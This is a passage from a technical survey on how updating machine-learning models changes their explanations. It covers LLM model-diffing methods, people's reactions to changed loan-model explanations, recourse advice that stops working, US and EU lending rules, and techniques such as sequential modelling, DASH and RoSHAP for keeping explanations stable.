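All these methods require the model's activations or its full output probabilities, which a company may not share. An outsider can still give two models the same prompts and ask a third model to describe how the answers differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues tested an improved version of this approach in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (February 2026). Their method used a language model to describe the differences between each pair of answers, then grouped similar descriptions and summarised each group as a hypothesis such as "model B gives more harmful advice".

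The competing method passed both models' answers through a separate "reader" model with a sparse autoencoder and looked for features that were active more often for one model's answers. Both methods used answers to 1,000 real user prompts. A language-model judge then tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. It measured how often the described behaviour appeared (frequency) and, when it appeared, how often the hypothesis was correct about which model showed it (accuracy).

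The two methods were about equally good on both measures in all three comparisons:

- **A Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice.** Both methods found the harmful advice. The judge saw it in only 3.4% of the test prompts, about 17 of them, but always in the right model. Only the language-model method noticed that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.
- **Two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.** Both methods found that the newer release used more tables. A direct count confirmed a rise from 0.7% to 13.9% of answers. The language model described the tables as a way to organise information, while the autoencoder method pointed to the characters that draw them.
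- **A Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman.** Both methods missed this assumption and reported side effects of the training, such as shorter answers.

The language-model method is a sensible place to start, since a plain description is easier to use than a list of punctuation marks. But the study does not show that internal access is unnecessary, because neither method had it. The autoencoder processed only the finished answers. The Gemma model's assumption rarely appeared in those answers, so no analysis of them could have found it reliably. Kempf and colleagues think internal access could plausibly have revealed it, but they didn't test this.

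The agents succeeded 91% of the time with activation differences and 39% without them. This is more direct evidence that internal access helps, though the models tested had unusually strong traces. Internal access also allows causal tests. If comparing answers shows that a new version refuses more often, steering or replacing activations can show whether a particular direction contributes to the refusals, as in the copyright example.

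### Does an old dictionary fit a new version?

Training a large dictionary takes a lot of computation, so a developer would like to reuse version A's dictionary for version B. Reuse could fail if a concept's direction has moved or if version B has a concept that isn't in the dictionary. A feature could also keep its direction but become active in different texts, which would make its old name misleading.

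Stage-wise diffing, which Trenton Bricken and colleagues proposed in 2024, accounts for some of these changes. The developer continues training version A's autoencoder on version B and tracks how each feature changes. This keeps the correspondence between old and new features, which training a second autoencoder from scratch would lose.

Some of that loss would come from training the dictionaries with different random seeds, not from the update. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny dictionary of 15 features on the same model five times with different seeds. On average, 93% of the features had a close match in another run. They cite earlier work that found a figure of only about 30% for large dictionaries. If a feature in version A's large dictionary has no match in a dictionary trained separately on version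 B, the seed alone could be the reason.

Venhoff and colleagues also tested how much of a reasoning model's ability they could rebuild from directions in its base model. The base model wrote the solution to a maths problem. Wherever the two models would have chosen different next tokens, a small dictionary for the reasoning model identified the type of reasoning step needed, such as checking a result. The researchers then steered the base model with a direction for that type of step.

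This recovered about 76% of the performance gap between the base and reasoning models for four models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for four models trained to imitate another model's written reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly taught models when to use steps they could already perform, while imitation taught them new ones. If so, an old dictionary should remain useful for longer after reinforcement learning than after imitation. This evidence is indirect because the researchers trained new directions in the base model to reproduce the reasoning model's choices instead of reusing an existing dictionary.

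A developer can check an old dictionary by measuring how accurately it reconstructs version B's activations. A large increase in error would show that the dictionary no longer fits, but it may fit poorly even when the error barely rises. Kassem and colleagues built their method because narrow fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour while hardly affecting the reconstruction error.

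## What changed explanations do to the people who use them

A lender's explanations are mainly for loan officers who make decisions with the model's help and refused applicants who want to know why. Updating the model can change the reasons both groups see without changing any decision.

### New reasons for the same predictions

In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) tested how people react when only a model's explanations change. American crowd workers judged 30 cases with the model's help. For each case, they made their own prediction, saw the model's prediction and the two features that contributed most to it according to SHAP, and then gave a final answer. They never learned whether they or the model were right.

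After 15 cases, the researchers told all participants that the model was being updated. Each participant then used one of three new versions, randomly assigned at the start. All three made the same predictions for the remaining 15 cases, but they differed in how many of the two listed features matched the ones the old model would have given: both, about one, or almost none.

Wang and Yin ran the experiment three times. In the first, participants judged whether a mushroom was poisonous, a subject most people know little about. In the other two, they predicted whether a borrower would default. In a pilot survey, 184 people had rated income, credit score and loan amount as the most relevant features for predicting default, and the borrower's state and two calendar months as the least relevant. One loan experiment therefore began with explanations based on odd features, which the update could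 replace with sensible ones, and the other did the reverse.

The table compares participants whose explanations changed almost completely with those whose explanations stayed the same. The effects are in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Mushrooms (361 people) | Loans, reasons became sensible (394) | Loans, reasons became odd (412) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | No reliable effect | +0.27 (0.00 to 0.53) | −0.20 (−0.41 to 0.02) |
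| Satisfaction | No reliable effect | +0.38 (0.12 to 0.63) | −0.39 (−0.60 to −0.17) |
| Agreement with the model | No reliable effect | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |

The effects on satisfaction are clear, but both intervals for trust just include zero. Trust changed more, by about half a standard deviation in each direction, among participants who had correctly answered three questions about the old model, because people who hadn't understood the old explanations had less reason to react to new ones.

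The bottom row matters most to a lender because it concerns what people did. New reasons had no reliable effect on how often people's final answers matched the model's. Wang and Yin made the changes unusually obvious, so they expect subtler ones to have no effect either. However, their measure also counts cases in which the participant agreed with the model from the start, which could hide a small effect. They also calculated how often people who initially disagreed with the model switched to its answer. Changes in the two measures correlated at only 0.63 to 0.69, so neither can fully replace the other.

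Participants who noticed a larger change in the explanations also tended to think the new model was more accurate, although all three new versions made identical predictions. Wang and Yin suggest that people expect an update to be an improvement. This finding is a correlation between two questionnaire answers, so it is weaker evidence than the randomised comparisons.

An experienced loan officer might react differently from a crowd worker earning four cents per correct answer. Real updates also tend to change predictions and reasons together, but the experiment deliberately kept the predictions fixed.

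### When nobody announces the update

Wang and Yin told participants about the update, but many companies change their models without telling users. In *What Lies Beneath?* (2023; conference version 2025), Mohanty, Lim and Luther tested whether people notice such changes. Each of the 252 participants ran eight searches for matches to American Civil War portraits, and the software randomly chose one of two face-recognition models for each search. After each search, participants judged whether the model was the same as before.

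Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.9% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. When it had changed, 57% reported a difference, but 62% also reported one when it had not. The two models differed greatly, with the old one returning an average of 378 possible matches and the new one 20. Participants relied mainly on how accurate each search had seemed, which also depended on the photograph.

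The study did not include explanations of the models, so it can't show whether a loan officer would notice new reasons. But it suggests that a lender can't rely on its staff to detect an update from the results alone.

### Advice that stops working

A change in the reason for a decision and a change in the decision itself are different problems for an applicant. Suppose version A scores applicants by 2 × income + 0.1 × credit score, with income in thousands of dollars, and approves anyone who reaches 160. An applicant with an income of 40 and a credit score of 600 gets 140. The lender compares her with a typical approved applicant, who has an income of 55 and a credit score of 700. Her lower income accounts for 30 points of the gap between their scores, and her lower credit score accounts for 10. The lender therefore tells her that income is the main reason she was rejected and that an income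 of 50 would be enough for approval.

Version B uses 0.5 × income + 0.2 × credit score, with the same pass mark.

| Her situation | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Income 40, credit score 600 | 140, refused, mainly for income | 140, refused, mainly for credit score |
| Income 50, credit score 600 | 160, approved | 145, refused, mainly for credit score |

In the first row, only the reason differs between the versions. In the second row, she has followed the advice, and the decision differs too. With her new income, she would also need a credit score of 675.

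She could have been refused even if her explanation had not changed. If the lender had kept version A's formula and raised the pass mark to 170, all her attributions would have stayed the same, but she would still have been refused at an income of 50. A lender that tracks only Δφ would miss this failure.

*Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju, 2020) is an early study of this problem. It proves a lower bound on the probability that an update invalidates advice, and shows that advice that takes less effort to follow is more likely to be invalidated. The advice that takes the least effort moves an applicant just past the pass mark, where a small change in the model can cause her to be rejected again.

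Kostrzewa and Zięba measured the trade-off on the HELOC loan data by generating advice for one model and testing it on their eight families of changed models. Distance is the average change per feature, relative to how much that feature typically varies.

| Method | Advice that still works | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter (standard, ignores updates) | 52% | 0.44 |
| Nearest approved example | 83% | 0.86 |
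| APΔS (allows for small parameter changes) | 95% | 0.36 |
| RobX, balanced setting | 100% | 0.96 |
| RobX, strictest setting | 100% | 1.37 |

The standard advice failed almost half the time, even though no family of model changes altered more than 5% of predictions on average across the four datasets. RobX directs an applicant to a point where the model's output is stable, and its advice required more than twice as much change as the standard advice.

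APΔS seems to avoid the trade-off on HELOC, but it is less reliable on other datasets. On the Breast Cancer data, only 11% of its recommendations remained valid with a new random seed. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether a person can make the recommended changes, and a larger change is of little use to someone who can't make it.

*ElliCE* (2026) looks for advice that works for an approximation of the whole Rashomon set. This should help when retraining picks another model that fits the same data well. But if lending conditions change, the next model may lie outside that set.

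Advice can also fail without a model update. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) considers settings where only a limited number of applicants can succeed. If a lender has money for ten loans and tells twenty people how to reach last month's lowest successful score, at least ten will be turned down even if all twenty follow the advice.

### What the law requires

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, American lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and to include every principal reason. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. Listing more than four reasons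 is unlikely to help the applicant.

The regulation quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* does not let a lender give only vague reasons, such as its internal standards or a failing score. The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) applies the same principle to AI and states that lenders can't rely on the reasons in the agency's sample forms if those reasons are inaccurate for the applicant.

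The CFPB does not require any particular method of choosing the reasons. For scoring systems, it gives two example methods, which compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among either people who only just passed or all applicants. The choice can change the order of the reasons. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for income and 12 for credit history. People who only just passed average 15 and 20, so her largest shortfall is in credit history. All applicants average 25 and 22, so her largest shortfall is in income. The lender may also calculate these averages while the system is in use, so her reasons could change even if the model doesn't.

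The CFPB's comment does not require a lender to give the same reasons after an update, or to approve an applicant who fixes the problem the lender named. In fact, a lender that installed version B but kept sending version A's reasons would break the accuracy rule. Because the rule concerns the system that scored the applicant, a letter can comply even if a model trained with another seed would have produced a different main reason.

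The European Union's AI Act classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires the company that provides such a system to make it transparent enough for the lender to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must also supply instructions that cover any changes to the system the provider planned in advance. These duties do not yet apply, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

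Article 13 protects the lender more directly than the applicant. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, covering the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither article requires explanations to stay the same from one version of the system to the next.

Technical papers sometimes imply a closer link between transparency rules and stable explanations than the rules contain. In a pilot study, Tahvildari retrained a random forest on altered credit data and described shifting explanations as a neglected gap in how institutions meet a transparency requirement. The shifts may well confuse applicants and auditors, but it is an inference that they put a lender in breach of the law. Under Regulation B, that inference is doubtful if each explanation accurately describes the model in use at the time.

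### Should explanations stay the same?

Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Maintaining Coherence in Explainable AI* that explanations should be consistent over time, as people expect of one another. If a loan officer tells an applicant that income matters most, the applicant will reasonably expect income to still matter next month. Consistency also helps the loan officer, who learns from experience when to rely on the model.

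The evidence for this second benefit mostly concerns predictions. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) cites experiments in which an update upset users' expectations of a model and made the joint decisions of users and model much less accurate until the users adapted. Those updates changed where the model made mistakes. The experiments are a good reason to keep correct predictions correct, but they do not show that the model's reasons for them must also stay the same.

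Wang and Yin's results are also evidence against keeping explanations the same for its own sake. Participants in the loan experiments became more satisfied when sensible reasons replaced odd ones, whereas a simple dislike of change would have lowered satisfaction in both experiments. They seem to have cared more about whether the reasons matched their own beliefs than about whether the reasons had changed.

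Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to which explanation a lender should give. A new version of the model might use a real but surprising pattern, and an accurate explanation of it would satisfy people less than the old one. People can also approve of a model for bad reasons. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) concerns explanations padded with correct details that do not help anyone judge whether the model is fair.

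The stronger objection to steady explanations is that they can be false. If version B relies mainly on credit score, telling an applicant that income still matters most leads her to work toward the wrong goal. It also keeps the loan officer from understanding why two similar applicants got different results before and after the update. Hatherley calls this "update opacity" and points out that even a good explanation of the current version doesn't remove it, because that explanation doesn't show what the previous version did.

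He considers explaining directly how the versions differ, such as why version A approved one applicant and version B refused a similar one. Developers could also issue an "update card" listing changes in performance, training data and known limitations. A comparison may only approximate the real change in the model, and a card may be too general to help with one decision. Both also give busy people more to read, and someone who gets a new card every other day will probably stop reading them.

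Dix and colleagues similarly suggest pointing out when a new explanation conflicts with an old one and, where possible, explaining why. Wang and Yin recommend drawing attention to the changed parts, but did not test this in their experiments. Simply telling users about an update may also help. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites one study in which doing so helped to repair trust after failures. But more trust is not always the right result. In another study it cites, users often kept trusting a model after an update had made it worse.

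An accurate explanation with a clear notice of what changed is therefore better for the loan officer than one that stays the same between versions. The applicant is owed more, because she may have spent months following the lender's advice, and an accurate explanation of version B doesn't make up for that time.

Another proposal by Dix and colleagues could help her. The lender would turn the old explanation into a decision rule for cases close to the original one, and use the new model for everyone else. In the example, it could promise to approve her if her income reached 50 within six months and her credit score did not fall. The advice would stay true because the lender had committed to it. However, the lender would make some loans that version B rates as too risky, and it would refuse a new applicant with the same income and credit score.

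## Keeping explanations stable through an update

A lender would break fewer promises to applicants if its updates changed its explanations less. It can train version B to stay close to version A, or it can train B as usual and report only explanations that would survive another retraining. Changes to training include strong weight decay and smooth activations, which made gradients more stable in experiments by Meyer and colleagues. Insurers have tested other changes because their contracts are short and they retrain often.

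### How far the curves move

An analyst can compare two versions of an additive model curve by curve. Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, define the mean squared shape function distance (MSS) as

MSS = Σⱼ (1/n) × Σᵢ [fⱼᴮ(xᵢ) − fⱼᴬ(xᵢ)]²,

where the outer sum runs over all curves and pair terms and the inner sum over n policyholders. A term that exists in only one version counts as zero in the other. The square root, RMSS, is on the same scale as the curves, which in this study add up to the logarithm of the prediction.

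Because the MSS is a sum, it splits exactly into a contribution from each feature or each policyholder. If the model has no pair terms and both versions' curves average zero over the reference population, the height of a feature's curve is its SHAP value. The MSS is then the average squared Δφ, summed over the features. Like Δφ, it doesn't include changes in the constant term, so an update that raised every premium by 5% would have an MSS of 0.

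The curves can also move while the predictions stay the same. Suppose half of an insurer's drivers are under 40, and the same half have held a licence for less than 15 years. An update raises the age curve by 0.1 for these drivers and lowers it by 0.1 for everyone else, and it does the opposite to the licence curve. The two shifts cancel for every driver, so no premium changes. But each curve adds 0.01 to the MSS, so the RMSS is 0.14. The data determine the sum of the two effects but not how to divide it between the features.

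Côté and Côté compared four types of model on three public car insurance datasets with 100,021 to 183,999 policyholders each. For each dataset, they predicted how often people claim, the average cost of a claim and the total cost, which gives nine cases. The table shows claim frequency on the beMTPL97 dataset. Deviance measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Model | RMSS | Average change in predictions | Deviance |
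|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.021 | 1.7% | 0.5371 |
| Additive with smooth curves | 0.159 | 3.2% | 0.5368 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.108 | 6.1% | 0.5346 |
| XGBoost | – | 7.5% | 0.5327 |

XGBoost has no RMSS because its trees can combine three or more features. The linear model's curves moved least on two of the three datasets, and its predictions changed least in seven of the nine cases. On the third dataset, norauto, which has only four features, the explainable boosting machine's curves moved less. Côté and Côté recommend the explainable boosting machine as a compromise between stability and accuracy. However, the accuracy gains in the table are small. XGBoost's deviance is only 0.8% below the linear model's, while its predictions changed more than four times as much.

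The smooth model's curves moved further than those of the explainable boosting machine, but its predictions changed only about half as much. Two possible reasons are cancellation and the large weight that squaring gives to a few extreme policies. If an update lowered one curve by 5 for one policy in 1,000 and changed nothing else, the RMSS would be 0.16, but predictions would change by only 0.1% on average. In the smooth model, most of the distance came from the curve for vehicle age, which moved mainly for very old cars, which have few records. In the explainable boosting machine, most of the pair terms with large contributions existed in only one of the two versions.

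These updates were milder than real ones because the customer population did not change between versions. The datasets have no dates, so Côté and Côté trained version A on a random 70% of version B's training records.

### Starting from the old model's predictions

Insurers can also build version B on top of version A, a technique called sequential modelling. Training starts from A's predictions and learns only a correction:

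log prediction of B = log prediction of A + correction.

For explainable boosting machines and XGBoost, this reduced the average change in predictions by 30% to 88%. It also cut the RMSS of the explainable boosting machine by about half or more in eight of the nine cases. In the ninth, claim costs on norauto, the RMSS rose by less than 5%, although the predictions still changed much less.

Sequential modelling made practically no difference to the linear models. Training a linear model finds the same best coefficients wherever it starts, so the correction makes up the whole difference between the old coefficients and the new ones. But boosting takes a limited number of small steps, so the final model depends on where it starts.

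Côté and Côté describe the loss of accuracy as negligible, since deviance rose by less than 1% in most cases. But the differences in deviance between models are often that small too. The next table gives the deviance for all three outcomes on beMTPL97.

| Outcome | Linear | Explainable boosting, from scratch | Explainable boosting, from A's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim frequency | 0.5371 | 0.5346 | 0.5352 |
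| Cost per claim | 2.0530 | 2.0469 | 2.0631 |
| Total cost | 75.29 | 75.26 | 76.88 |

For cost per claim, a 0.8% increase in error was enough to make the explainable boosting machine less accurate than the linear model. For total cost, an increase of about 2% did the same. For claim frequency, the explainable boosting machine kept about three quarters of its advantage over the linear model. An insurer should therefore compare the accuracy lost by keeping explanations stable with the accuracy gained by using the more complex model instead of a simple one.

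Another remedy is to reuse the old model's settings, such as tree depth, which developers usually choose again at every update. For an XGBoost model of claim frequency on beMTPL97, tuning gave a depth of 3 for version A and 5 for version B. Reusing A's settings for B cut the average change in predictions from 7.5% to 4.0%, with no loss of accuracy.

Most of the other gains from fixed settings were smaller, and some may be due to chance. For total cost on the pg15training dataset, the search had produced identical settings for both versions of the explainable boosting machine. Fixing them should have changed nothing, but the RMSS still fell by 3.9%, probably because training is partly random. Reusing the pair terms too often made little further difference.

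A company can also update its model less often. Zanotti (2025), in *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten forecasting models on three large datasets and found that less frequent retraining preserved and often improved forecast stability. However, these results are about predictions, not explanations.

When a network learns new classes one after another, developers can mix stored examples of the old classes into the new training data. *A Protocol for Continual Explanation of SHAP* (Cossu, Spinnato and colleagues, 2023) found that this kept SHAP values stable in feedforward and convolutional networks, but not in fully trained recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step.

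### Averaging SHAP values over many models

If the lender does not want to change how it trains its model, it can train extra models only to explain them. Caraker and colleagues propose DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), which averages a feature's importance over M independently trained models:

φ̄ⱼ = (1/M) × Σₘ φⱼ(fₘ).

Suppose income and deposits are interchangeable, and each model gives one of them an importance of 8 and the other 2. If 13 of 25 models favour income, the average importance is 5.12 for income and 4.88 for deposits. Income still ranks first, but only because one more model favours it than favours deposits.

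DASH therefore needs a rule for ties. The lender calculates the gap between the two features in each model, then divides the average gap by its standard error. The average gap is 0.24 and the standard error is 1.22, so the ratio is 0.2. Caraker and colleagues call a pair unstable if the ratio is below 1.96, so the lender would report income and deposits as tied. A tie can also mean that the lender trained too few models to detect a real difference.

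The number of models needed depends on the pair. If the gap has mean μ and standard deviation σ across models, keeping the risk of a reversed order below 5% takes about

M = 2.71 × σ²/μ².

A pair with a gap of 2 and a standard deviation of 4 needs 11 models. If two features are truly interchangeable, the gap μ is zero, and no number of models is enough. In the Breast Cancer data, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei would need about 120 models.

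Caraker and colleagues say this estimate agrees with their experiment, in which the pair's order still flipped 29.8% of the time with 25 models and never with 50. But the formula predicts that flips are fairly common even at 50. They seem to have drawn their ensembles from a pool of only 50 models. If so, every ensemble of 50 contained the same models, and the order could not flip.

On artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate from 18.7% to 3.7%. Recomputing SHAP on many resamples for a single model left the flip rate at 18.8%, because resampling removes only the noise in the estimate, not the effect of training one model instead of another.

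*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* tests a more elaborate version. It trains 200 XGBoost models with varied settings and lets each tree use only some of the features. It then discards the less accurate models and averages up to 30 that use the features in different ways. The table gives the average rank correlation between the rankings from repeated runs.

| Dataset | One tuned model | Average over seeds | Full DASH |
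|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductor (81 features) | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California Housing (8 features) | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

Averaging over seeds provides most of the benefit, and explanations on California Housing had little instability to remove. The first column also overstates the effect of changing only the seed, because each run used the best of 30 models with different settings.

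Forcing the models to differ can shift credit to the wrong feature, because models that cannot always use the right feature learn to rely on one correlated with it. In a simulation with two correlated features, only one affected the outcome, so the other should have received no credit. At a correlation of 0.9, it received 6.8% from the single tuned model, 7.4% from the average over seeds and 8.9% from full DASH. At 0.95, DASH gave it 17.3%.

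### Rewarding features that stay steady

An average treats a feature that scores 5 in every model like one that alternates between 2 and 8. Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, propose a score that favours the steady one. They draw many resamples of the records, retrain the model on each and add up the sizes of a feature's SHAP values over the records left out. The score is

RoSHAP = (1 − P₀) × m²/s,

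where P₀ is the share of runs in which the feature gets no credit at all, m is its median total in the other runs and s is the standard deviation over all runs. A feature with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 that always gets some credit scores 50. One with a median of 12, a standard deviation of 12 and no credit in a fifth of the runs scores 9.6, although its typical contribution is larger.

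Xiang and colleagues tested the score on simulated data with 600 records and 1,000 features, only ten of them related to the outcome. With 1,000 resamples, eight of the ten ranked in the top 12 and the lowest ranked 85th. With only 10 resamples, eight were still in the top 12, but the lowest ranked 317th. A single SHAP run put five of the ten in the top 12 and assigned no importance to the feature with the strongest signal.

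The test compares many retrained models with one, so it does not show that the formula is better than a plain average over the same resamples. The advantage over existing rankings was also less clear on real data. On a dataset of musk molecules, models trained on each method's top features performed about equally well.

The formula can also mislead when features are correlated. Suppose income and deposits again alternate between 8 and 2, while a third feature always scores close to 3, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Income and deposits each have a median of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, so their RoSHAP is 8.3. The third feature has a RoSHAP of 18 and ranks first, although income and deposits together contribute 10 in every model. DASH would score the three features 5, 5 and 3, which is a better guide to what the models use.

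### An average of models nobody deployed

These averages may describe a model that the lender doesn't use. In the earlier example of income and deposits, some good models were close to 2 × income and others to 2 × deposits. Averaging equal numbers of both gives the two features equal credit, which correctly explains the model income + deposits. But if the lender deployed 2 × income, deposits would have no effect on its decisions, and a refusal letter that named them would be wrong, however many models were averaged.

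Caraker and colleagues reply that people ask two different questions: what one particular model learned (model-level), and what this kind of model tends to learn from the data (population-level). DASH addresses only the second. For debugging a deployed model, they advise reporting its own SHAP values, with a warning about instability, alongside the average. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* similarly treats DASH as an offline audit, like a stress test, that leaves the deployed model unchanged.

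This reply is convincing as long as the two explanations are kept separate. The applicant needs the model-level explanation because the lender used one model to refuse her. The lender's validation team needs both, since a large difference between them shows that the deployed model's ranking depends on its seed.

Population-level feature rankings, which are averaged over seeds to remove the effect of randomness in training, still depend on the type of model. Balfaqih and Arief averaged the rankings for each of six types of model over 20 seeds. The overlap between the top five features still ranged from 0.11 to 1.00, depending on which two types were compared.

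The lender could also make the two questions the same by deploying a model that returns the average output of the 25 models. Shapley values are linear, so averaging the 25 models' signed SHAP values gives the exact SHAP values of this averaged model, provided that all use the same reference population and output scale. The lender would have to run all 25 models for every applicant and average each applicant's signed values, as the full version of DASH does, rather than the importance scores in the formula above.

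### Anchored to a mistake

The most serious risk of training for stability is that version B inherits version A's mistakes. Suppose version A deducts 10 points from self-employed applicants because of an error in old records, and the true effect is zero. After the lender corrects the records, a model trained from scratch starts with no deduction. Version B, which starts from A's predictions, begins with the full 10-point deduction. If training removes 60% of it before stopping, B still deducts 4 points. Yet B scores better on any measure of stability than the model trained from scratch, because its attribution changed by 6 points instead of 10.

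The insurance study could not reveal this risk, which is the main danger of sequential modelling. Both versions were trained on data from the same population, so A had no outdated patterns to pass on.

*From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* (2026) describes an industrial model that engineers updated repeatedly by transfer learning, which builds on what an earlier model has learned. The order of the most important features stayed nearly the same, even though the data and their relationship to the outcome had drifted. The paper treats this as evidence that the ranking is accurate and the models are stable. However, an update method that preserved an outdated ranking would produce the same pattern. Comparing the ranking with that of a model trained from scratch on recent data would help to distinguish the two possibilities.

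A lender's decisions can also keep it from discovering an old mistake. If version A refuses nearly all self-employed applicants, the lender will rarely see whether they would have repaid. Hardt (2026) gives some grounds for optimism about such feedback in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proving that suitably regularised retraining converges to the direction of the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, even if the model strongly influences the rest. But there is still no repayment data to retrain on for loans the lender never made.

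To check for inherited errors, the lender can train a second version B from scratch and compare how accurately the two predict recent outcomes for each group of applicants. If the one trained from scratch is clearly more accurate for the self-employed, the lender should give up the stable explanation for them. For groups with few recent loans, the lender would first have to approve some applicants whom version A would have refused.
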